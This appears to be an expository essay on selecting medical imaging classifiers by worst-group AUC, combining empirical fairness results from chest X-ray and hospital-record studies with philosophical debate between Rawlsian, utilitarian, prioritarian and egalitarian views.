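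Race differences in AUC were significant in 40 models, but only when all hospitals were pooled. The racial mix of test patients differed between hospitals (all the Hispanic or Latino patients were from MIMIC-CXR), so a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between races. Choosing a model by worst-group AUC on pooled data could therefore partly favor performance at one hospital.

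Groups with fewer false positives also tended to have more missed findings, as in the worked example. In MIMIC-CXR, the same race group had the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, against about 29 expected if the two were unrelated. Among patients under 40, Hispanic or Latino patients had a median false positive rate of 13% and a median sensitivity of 50%, compared with 28% and 70% for white patients. The pattern was weaker in CheXpert, where the two coincided in 48 models against 39 expected.

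Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the tests on 299 further models from 23 encoders. They had trained 22 of the encoders themselves, with different methods and data, and left the last untrained, with random weights. Again, no race difference in AUC was significant in either hospital, while the false positive rate differed significantly in 259 models in MIMIC-CXR and 140 in CheXpert. Training encoders on equal numbers of images from each race category didn't remove the difference in false positive rate. The median difference within hospitals was 0.096 for those encoders, 0.093 for the untrained one and 0.092 for the public ones.

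The results for sex were mostly similar. In four of the five datasets, no model's AUC differed significantly between men and women. In the fifth, PadChest from Spain, eight of 54 models had a significant difference. Seven of those eight detect an enlarged heart, and their AUC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women. The false positive rate differed significantly by sex in most models in MIMIC-CXR (93 of 117) and PadChest (46 of 54). It differed in fewer than half of the models in CheXpert (55 of 117) and VinDr-CXR (36 of 90), a Vietnamese dataset, and in none of the 54 in the NIH dataset.

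These results don't show that the race groups have equal AUCs. Tests of AUC and sensitivity are weaker because both measures depend mostly on patients with the finding, who are much rarer than those without it. A shift in scores that creates a 12-point gap in false positive rate should usually create a sizeable gap in sensitivity too, yet no model had a significant sensitivity gap. The researchers also shuffled the race labels and added noise to one group's scores. The test detected the resulting AUC difference only 25% of the time when the median difference was 0.042, and 64% of the time when it was 0.078. It could therefore have missed a real AUC gap of 0.05 between race groups.

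### Choosing a model or adjusting the threshold

If each candidate has about the same AUC in every group, its worst-group AUC is close to its typical group AUC. Worst-group selection then picks the candidate that ranks patients best in general, which is usually the one with the highest overall AUC.

The encoders that Lotfinia and colleagues trained fit this description. Encoders trained on X-rays paired with their written reports led to a higher overall AUC than encoders trained by either of the other two methods in all 104 comparisons, and the lowest AUC among the race groups was significantly higher in 76 of them. Both selection rules would therefore mostly have favored the same encoders. Age groups within a hospital, however, differed significantly in AUC in 64 of the 117 models, so a developer who groups patients by age has real differences in AUC to work with.

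Changing thresholds is a more direct way to address differences in error rates. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) compared more than 11,000 models on 11 tasks from six datasets. In every case, adjusting the outputs of the most accurate model after training could achieve any of the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates. This suggests that a developer who wants equal error rates can choose the most accurate model and adjust it afterwards. The study measured performance by accuracy, so the result may not hold when models are chosen by AUC.

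Using separate thresholds also requires the hospital to know each patient's group when it uses the model, and Kallus and Zhou note that laws against treating groups differently tend to require the same threshold for everyone. Thresholds are also harder to set accurately for small groups. With 20 positive validation cases, the estimated sensitivity of a threshold meant to give 80% sensitivity has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers examine thresholds before retraining a model, but they did not test any method of changing them.

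### Why developers still use AUC

The main argument for AUC is that developers often choose a model before anyone has set a threshold, and different hospitals may set different ones. A model that looks fairer at one threshold can look less fair at another. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) make this argument for toxic-comment detectors in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. A threshold is also easy to change later, whereas fixing a poor ranking within a group requires a better model. It therefore makes sense to select models for ranking, provided that someone deals with thresholds afterwards.

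AUC's other advantage is that it does not depend on disease rates, which often differ between groups. In the chest X-rays that *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* used, 28.5% of patients up to 40 had fluid around the lungs, compared with 45.6% of those over 60. A measure that compares the share of each group that a model labels positive would show a gap even for a perfect model.

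AUC also does not show how likely a patient with a positive call is to have the outcome, which depends on how common the outcome is. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, estimates that a tool with an AUC of 0.70 is correct in about 70% of its positive calls if half of people have the outcome, about 25% if one in ten do, and about 10% if 3% do.

Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for uncommon conditions. Precision is the share of positive calls that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show how the two areas differ. If FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t and F(t) is the share of all patients who score above t, then

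AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of FPR(t) / F(t),

where both averages use the scores of the positive cases as thresholds. Dividing by F(t) gives extra weight to errors among the highest scores. These scores mostly belong to the group in which the condition is more common, so a rule based on AUPRC can favor improvements for that group.

McDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulation that resembles model selection. The condition affected 5% of one group and 1% of the other. At each of 25 steps, they generated 15 slightly reshuffled versions of the scores and kept the best one. When they chose by overall AUC, the AUCs of both groups rose together. When they chose by AUPRC, the AUC of the group where the condition was rarer fell. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates. Where the rates differed more, AUPRC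 favored the higher-rate group more strongly than AUC did.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a chest X-ray study, measures fairness by the largest difference in AUPRC between subgroups. A model that scores patients at random has an AUPRC equal to the disease rate, so two groups with different disease rates can have different AUPRCs even if the model ranks patients equally well within each.

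### Other selection criteria

Cross-group AUC can reveal an offset between groups. In the worked example, positives from group A outscore negatives from group B in 9 of 16 pairs (0.56), and positives from group B outscore negatives from group A in 15 of 16 (0.94). Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax AUC Fairness*, propose to maximize the lowest of all these values:

maximize min over a and b of AUC(a, b),

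where a and b can be the same group or different groups. This formula would give the example model 0.56 instead of 0.81.

They used it as a training objective and chose when to stop training by the highest validation loss of any group pair. On four datasets, including income and loan default records, the method kept at least 99% of the overall AUC of a model trained for overall AUC alone. Their fairness measure, the lowest of the four AUCs divided by the highest, was 0.003 to 0.022 higher than for the method from *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020), which penalizes only differences between cross-group AUCs. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs. The experiment also combines a new training method with a new stopping rule, so it can't show what selecting an ordinary model by the lowest of the four AUCs would achieve.

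Borkan and colleagues compare comments that mention a group, such as Muslims or women, with all other comments. They calculate a subgroup AUC and two cross-group AUCs. One cross-group AUC compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't, and the other compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't. According to slides published by Data Council, the toxic-comment competition that used a power mean with p = −5 drew more than 3,000 teams and scored entries by these three measures and overall AUC.

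Borkan and colleagues show that cross-group AUC is still unaffected by an offset between the groups' scores if the positives in each group outscore all the negatives in the other. It can also penalize a model for real differences in risk between groups. The COMPAS scores that Kallus and Zhou studied were well calibrated within each race but had very different cross-group AUCs. Kallus and Zhou rescaled one group's scores without changing their order, which brought the two cross-group AUCs to 0.724 and 0.716 but lowered overall AUC from 0.743 to 0.730. They doubt that such an adjustment is always appropriate.

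Another option is to select models by the lowest sensitivity of any group at a fixed specificity. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) measures sensitivity at 95% specificity both with a separate threshold for each subgroup and with one threshold for everyone. With separate thresholds, sensitivity depends only on how the model ranks patients within each group, so adding a constant to one group's scores has no effect. A shared threshold reflects clinical use, but a group can then have high sensitivity simply because the model calls too many of its healthy members positive, and a rule based on sensitivity alone would not penalize this.

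Sensitivity at 95% specificity is noisier than AUC. If scores follow a bell curve, a model with an AUC of 0.80 catches about 32% of positives at that specificity. With 20 positives, the standard error of that sensitivity is about 0.10, compared with 0.061 for the AUC.

Unlike AUC, worst-group loss responds to offsets and poor calibration, because it uses the scores themselves. But the group with the highest loss may simply be the one with the most disease, as in the hospital-record study, where selecting by worst-group loss brought little gain.

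A developer can also select for error rates and AUC together. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, add a training penalty that applies when the positives of the lowest-scoring group or the negatives of the highest-scoring group are hard to separate from the opposite class. They chose its strength on validation data by balancing AUC against a measure of unequal error rates:

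disparity = 1 − ½ × (lowest sensitivity / highest sensitivity + lowest false positive rate / highest false positive rate).

For groups A and B in the worked example, the disparity is 1 − ½ × (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.375. The penalty reduced the average disparity across age, race and sex from 0.354 to 0.226 on 3,300 eye scans and from 0.254 to 0.127 on 82,282 chest X-rays. AUC fell by 0.006 on the eye scans and 0.007 on the X-rays. Kurian and colleagues compared the penalty with five other training methods, but not with an ordinary model that had a separate threshold for each group, so their results don't show whether changing the training works better than adjusting the thresholds afterwards.

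## Whether the worst-served group should decide

A hospital can still adjust thresholds after it receives a model, but by then the developer has settled whose results mattered most in choosing it. The case for letting the worst-served group settle that choice has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Choosing a model distributes accurate results and errors among groups of patients.
2. Candidates with nearly the same overall AUC can differ in how well they serve each group.
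3. The people who are worst off have a claim that comes before everyone else's.
4. The group with the lowest AUC is the worst off.
5. Developers should therefore choose the candidate with the highest worst-group AUC.

Premise 2 holds for only some sets of candidate models. On the chest X-rays in *MEDFAIR*, changing the selection rule changed worst-group AUC by only about 0.003. If the candidates barely differ, it hardly matters whether the rest of the argument is sound.

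Premise 1 is true as long as someone acts on the scores, since a patient gains nothing from a better ranking if nobody orders the scan. The premise also applies to the usual rule. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) points out that design decisions encode value judgments, including the standard decision to maximize accuracy. Overall AUC doesn't count patients equally, since it gives the pairs within a small group less weight than the group's share of patients.

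### What Rawls's principle covers

Zong and colleagues take max-min fairness from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that larger gains for many people cannot justify sacrifices imposed on a few. To find fair principles, he imagines people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He argues that they would choose the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

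Rawls wrote this principle for the basic structure of society, not for anything like a classifier. According to an essay from the Prindle Institute (2026), that structure consists of the constitution, the courts, property law, the economy and the family. The principle also covers much broader goods than accurate diagnoses. Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls's later defense of it starts from an equal division of income and wealth.

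Rawls's reasons fit model selection badly too. He thought people should follow the maximin rule, which judges each option by its worst outcome, only in unusual conditions, when they can't estimate the odds, have little to gain above a guaranteed minimum, and face some intolerable outcomes. A developer knows roughly how large each group is and can replace the model next year. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) later defended the difference principle without relying on that rule, but he was still writing about how income is distributed in a whole economy.

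Applying the principle to one model at a time can even defeat its purpose. Suppose that a hospital has to choose two tools, and that the options bring these amounts of health benefit to groups A and B:

| Tool | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First tool | A 10, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |
| Second tool | A 3, B 10 | A 4, B 4 |

Max-min fairness picks option 2 for each tool, which gives each group a total of 8. Option 1 for both tools would have given each group 13. The difference principle lacks an "aggregation property" (Franke, 2024, *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*). Satisfying the principle in every separate model does not guarantee that society as a whole satisfies it, as the online essay *Towards Just AI Systems* explains.

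### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought that the difference principle gives the wrong answer wherever it differs from maximizing the average benefit. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes a doctor who has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would live a few more months with the drug. Under the difference principle, the second patient gets the drug because he is worse off, no matter how little he gains or how much the other patient loses.

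Rawls replied that the criterion was not meant for cases such as a doctor's treatment of patients, because maximin is "a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi answered that scale makes no difference. A health service faces the same question when it decides whether scarce staff should treat the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill. If Rawls is right about the scope of his principle, it doesn't apply to choosing a classifier, and if Harsanyi is right, it applies but his objection to it has to be answered. In either case, Premise 3 needs some other support.

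The objection can be restated in AUCs. Suppose that each year a hospital sees 900 people with a disease in group A and 100 in group B. Candidate P has an AUC of 0.95 in group A and 0.800 in group B, while candidate Q has 0.805 and 0.801. Worst-group selection picks Q. Suppose that in each group the scores of patients with and without the disease follow bell curves of equal width, and that the hospital accepts false alarms for 10% of the healthy patients. Compared with P, Q would find one more case in group B every five years and miss about 340 more cases in group A every year.

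Harsanyi proposed that people choosing principles should assume an equal chance of being anyone in society, which leads them to maximize the average benefit. This rule favors P, which has an average AUC of 0.935 when weighted by group size, over Q, which has 0.805. Harsanyi argued that people who follow maximin act as if they were certain to be the worst-off person, and that nothing justifies so high a probability.

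A defender of worst-group selection can answer that pairs like P and Q are rare. In *MEDFAIR*, selecting by worst-group AUC instead of overall AUC raised the worst-served group's AUC by an average of 1.1 points and lowered overall AUC by an average of 0.5 points. Harsanyi expected the two approaches to agree in most everyday situations, but he thought only the cases where they disagree can show which one is better. A developer could also cap the loss any group may suffer. That would deal with Q, but the developer would be conceding that the worst-served group's claim is not absolute.

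Philosophers have not settled the dispute. *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* (Motchoulski and Smolenski, 2019) defends the difference principle against an argument that Rawls's own choosers would reject it. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* calls the dispute a standoff. It finds the argument for maximin uncompelling, but it also treats the sum of benefits as only one of many quantities that morality might require us to maximize.

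### Extra weight instead of absolute priority

One of those other quantities gives extra weight to the worse off without letting them override everyone else. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, takes an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel in which a family can move to a city, where a disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where his healthy sibling would flourish. Parfit puts the healthy child's well-being at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the larger total, but a person might reasonably choose the city. The underlying idea, which Parfit calls the Priority View and which is now often called prioritarianism, is that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. A large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh a benefit to someone worse off.

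As a selection rule, this becomes

choose m to maximize the sum over g of (share of patients in g) × w_g × AUC_g(m),

where w_g is larger for worse-off groups. With a weight of 1 for group A, the weight for group B determines which of the four example candidates wins:

| Group B's share of patients | M1 wins | M2 wins | M3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | weight below 0.4 | 0.4 to 2 | above 2 |
| 10% | weight below 3.6 | 3.6 to 18 | above 18 |

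If the groups are equally large, even someone who weights them equally would choose M2. If group B is a tenth of the patients, M3 is the better choice only if a gain for a patient in B counts more than 18 times as much as the same gain for a patient in A. Preferring Q to P would require a weight above 1,300. Worst-group selection amounts to giving the worst-served group unlimited weight.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the weight and defend it. Parfit accepts that there may be no precise answer to how large a benefit to the better off must be to outweigh a smaller one to the worse off. Max-min fairness doesn't require choosing a weight, though Harsanyi thought rigid rules of this kind give definite answers only by ignoring real dilemmas.

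AUC is also a poor unit for this calculation. In Parfit's examples, each unit is an equal benefit whoever receives it, but equal gains in AUC can produce different gains in sensitivity. With bell-curve scores and a 10% false positive rate, raising AUC from 0.80 to 0.81 increases sensitivity by about 2 percentage points, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.96 increases sensitivity by about 3.

### Levelling down and the egalitarian reply

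The Priority View gives no weight to the gap between groups. Parfit compares being badly off to living at a high altitude, where people would find it just as hard to breathe even if nobody lived lower down. A prioritarian would therefore welcome RandAugment, which usually helped both groups and widened the gap between them in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

People who value equality for its own sake, whom Parfit calls telic egalitarians, disagree. He raises the Levelling Down Objection against them. If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that brought the better off down to everyone else's level would be an improvement in one respect, although it helped nobody. So would blinding everyone who can see. Parfit thinks the objection has great force but is not decisive.

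Temkin defends the egalitarians in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He traces the objection to an assumption he calls the Slogan, that one situation can't be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. He argues that prioritarians can't rely on this way of thinking either, because they believe that helping a worse-off person makes the outcome better than giving an equal benefit to someone better off, and so they too judge outcomes by more than the amount of good that people receive. Temkin accepts that universal blindness would be better in one respect, because it would be less unfair, but he would not blind anyone, since equality is only one of the things that matter. Parfit (2012) replies that a moral theory must be right about which facts can make an outcome better, as well as reaching the right verdict overall.

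Neither side of this debate supports choosing a model by the smallest AUC gap alone. That rule would select M4, which is worse than M3 for both groups. Temkin could say that M4's smaller gap makes it better in one respect, but he would have to weigh that against the losses to both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that research on fair machine learning has slipped into "strict egalitarianism by default", because gaps are easier to measure than people's welfare. They object that levelling down harms well-served patients without benefiting anyone, fails to show them equal concern, and wastes a chance to help disadvantaged groups.

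They use "levelling down" only for losses that are not needed to produce a gain for anyone else. By that standard, moving from M1 to M3 is not levelling down, because M3 is the only candidate with an AUC of 0.81 for group B. But if M3's advantage in group B were only validation noise, group A would lose 0.06 in AUC and group B would gain nothing.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rates, which are levels of performance that a system must reach for every group. In the example, a developer could choose the model with the highest overall AUC among those that reach a minimum AUC in both groups. A minimum of 0.78 gives M2, and a minimum of 0.80 gives M3. If the minimum were 0.82, which no candidate reaches in group B, the developer would have to improve the model or withhold it, whereas the other rules always select a candidate.

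### Whether the lowest AUC marks the worst-off group

Premise 4 is the weakest, because the group with the lowest AUC is often not disadvantaged in any other sense. In the Stanford records that Pfohl and colleagues used, white patients had the lowest AUC of any racial group, and men had a lower AUC than women. Kallus and Zhou's model of reoffending had a lower subgroup AUC for white defendants than for Black defendants. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging* that a single model was less accurate on images of light skin than of dark skin, although most of the training images showed light skin. A max-min rule would have put white or light-skinned people first in all three cases, but by Rawls's measure of income and wealth they are not the least advantaged group in the United States.

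A defender could say that accurate prediction is the only good a classifier distributes, and that the group with the least of it should come first whatever its other advantages. This position is coherent, but it no longer follows from premise 3, which is about how badly off people are.

AUC also doesn't measure how much is at stake. Stanford patients aged 18 to 30 and those aged 75 to 90 both had an AUC of 0.73, so a max-min rule would treat the two groups as equally badly served. About 170 of the younger patients and 1,400 of the older ones died. A better ranking could help prevent about eight times as many deaths in the older group, but each death prevented in the younger group would save more years of life. Errors can also do more harm in one group than in another, for example when a disease progresses faster in that group and a missed case is more often fatal.

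A low AUC may also mean that the diagnosis is harder to make in that group. Zong and colleagues list this among the causes of bias that they could not separate. If no model could do much better than 0.81 in group B, that group would nearly always be the worst served. Tiny differences in its AUC would then usually decide which model was selected, even if the models differed greatly in group A.

One way around this is to measure how far each model falls short of the best result any candidate achieves in each group. M1 falls 0.07 short in group B, M3 0.06 short in group A, and M4 0.12 short in group A. M2 is 0.02 short in both groups, so its largest shortfall is smaller than any other model's.

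But a group's best result so far may be low because of neglect rather than biology. When a radiologist checked the chest X-ray labels that Zhang and colleagues used, the radiologist agreed with the labels least often for patients over 80. Using a rule that treats low performance as the limit for such a group would also mean accepting the poor records behind it. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to investigate the cause of a gap whenever they can, and applying a selection rule doesn't do this.

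### Who draws the groups

Worst-group selection protects only the groups that someone has listed. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes such rules as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them, because each group's result is an average over its members. Selection therefore gives no extra weight to people whom a model serves badly if the rest of their group does well. The paper calls the unfairness that group measures can miss in this way "fairness gerrymandering."

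Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, show how much a list of groups can leave out. They built a model to predict which hospital patients would deteriorate and tested it on 60,998 admissions, where its overall AUC was 0.986. They then searched for subgroups that the model served badly, using 91 characteristics, including age, sex, more than 80 illnesses and how the patient arrived.

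| Subgroup | Patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Anemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 |
| Sepsis and anemia | 606 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 |

These are five of the 13 subgroups that the search found. None of the 13 is defined by age or sex, and nine combine two or more characteristics, so checking one characteristic at a time would have missed those nine. Many of these patients were seriously ill, which gives premise 4 more support than the comparisons by race do. In the same study, training on more patients with anemia and lung disease raised both that subgroup's AUC and the overall AUC, so the subgroup's needs did not conflict with everyone else's.

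Redrawing the groups can change which model is chosen. Suppose that group A in the four-model example consists of two smaller groups, and that in one of them M3 has an AUC of 0.75 and M2 has 0.82. M3's worst-group AUC falls from 0.81 to 0.75, while M2's stays at 0.79, so M2 is now the choice.

Repeatedly splitting groups does not solve the problem, because the estimates soon become too noisy to use. Rawls faced a related problem and, according to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), gave priority to the average or total benefit of a least advantaged group that includes more people than the very worst off. Averaging within a group is therefore consistent with his view. However, he had a theory of which differences between people matter, whereas developers often use whatever groups the database records.

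### Diagnosis and scarce resources

Zong and colleagues suggest max-min fairness for diagnosis, where helping one patient need not harm another, and equal performance for allocating limited resources, such as intensive care beds. They argue that max-min fairness fits diagnosis better because levelling down violates doctors' duties to do good and avoid harm.

The duty to avoid harm is a clearer argument against the gap rule than for worst-group selection. A developer who replaces M1 with M3 makes diagnosis worse for group A. Whether that is a harm depends on whether group A was entitled to M1's accuracy.

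The two settings also overlap. A positive result usually leads to a scan or an appointment, and those are limited. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a health authority that can afford to screen only a fixed percentage of the population. The model's scores then determine who gets screened, even though the task is diagnosis.

An equal AUC also doesn't make an allocation fair. In the earlier example, the model's scores were 0.2 higher in group B, but both groups had an AUC of 0.81 with or without this offset. If a hospital gave four beds to the patients with the highest scores, three would go to group B, including one for a patient without the condition, while three patients in group A who had the condition would get none. Without the offset, two patients from each group would get a bed, and all four would have the condition.

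### A separate model for each group

The argument assumes that one model must serve everyone. If a hospital knows each patient's group, it could use M1 for group A and M3 for group B, with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.81. Each group would then get its best result, so nobody would have to decide whose interests come first.

Xu and colleagues take this approach to training. They argue that fairness in medicine should mean the highest possible accuracy for each group, and that a hospital should not give up accuracy for one group when it can use more computing power instead. The hard part is deciding which data to use. They tested this on 16,577 skin images covering 114 conditions. For light skin, a model trained on the four lightest of six skin types was 2.1% more accurate than one trained on all the images. For dark skin, training only on dark-skin images worked worse than training only on light-skin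 images, probably because there were far fewer dark-skin images.

The SPARE method therefore trains each group's model on everyone's images but weights them differently. An image gets more weight if it is close to the boundary between diagnoses, because the model learns more from such cases. It also gets more weight if it resembles the target group's images. On this dataset, SPARE improved accuracy over earlier methods by 3.7% for dark skin and 4.0% for light skin. These gains don't show how much a separate model adds when the hospital has to choose it on a small validation set.

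Results were less encouraging in the hospital-record study by Pfohl and colleagues, where separate models improved calibration for some groups but did not clearly improve AUC. Separate models also raise the same legal problem as separate thresholds, and some patients will not fit any of the categories. If the hospital has to rank all patients on a single list, it can compare scores from two models only if both are well calibrated.

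### The duty to search among near-equal models

A more modest argument, which doesn't depend on Rawls or on a separate model for each group, starts from the fact that many models can be equally accurate at a task and still differ in their predictions for individuals and their effects on groups. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) call this model multiplicity. When two models are equally accurate, accuracy can't justify using the more harmful one. Developers therefore have a duty to look for a less harmful alternative, since stopping at the first accurate model may impose a harm that was easy to avoid.

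This replaces premise 3 with the claim that developers should not do avoidable harm, which utilitarians, prioritarians and egalitarians could all accept. In the four-model example, a developer who treats overall AUCs within 0.01 of the best as equal would compare only M1 and M2, and would choose M2 for its higher worst-group AUC. M3 would be excluded because its overall AUC is 0.04 below M1's. Forde and colleagues trained 50 nearly identical chest X-ray models, which suggests that such near-ties may be common.

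The demands of the duty depend on which models count as equally good. With a tolerance of 0.04, M3 would qualify as well, and the rule would again give the worst-served group nearly all the influence. The developer would also have to check the loss in each group.

The duty to search for a less harmful model also needs a limit. Each extra training run costs money, and a longer search is more likely to find a model that looks less harmful only by luck. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, gains on validation data often did not carry over to test data. A reasonable search would therefore fix the number of runs, the tolerance and the groups in advance, then test the chosen model on patients whose data were not used to select it.
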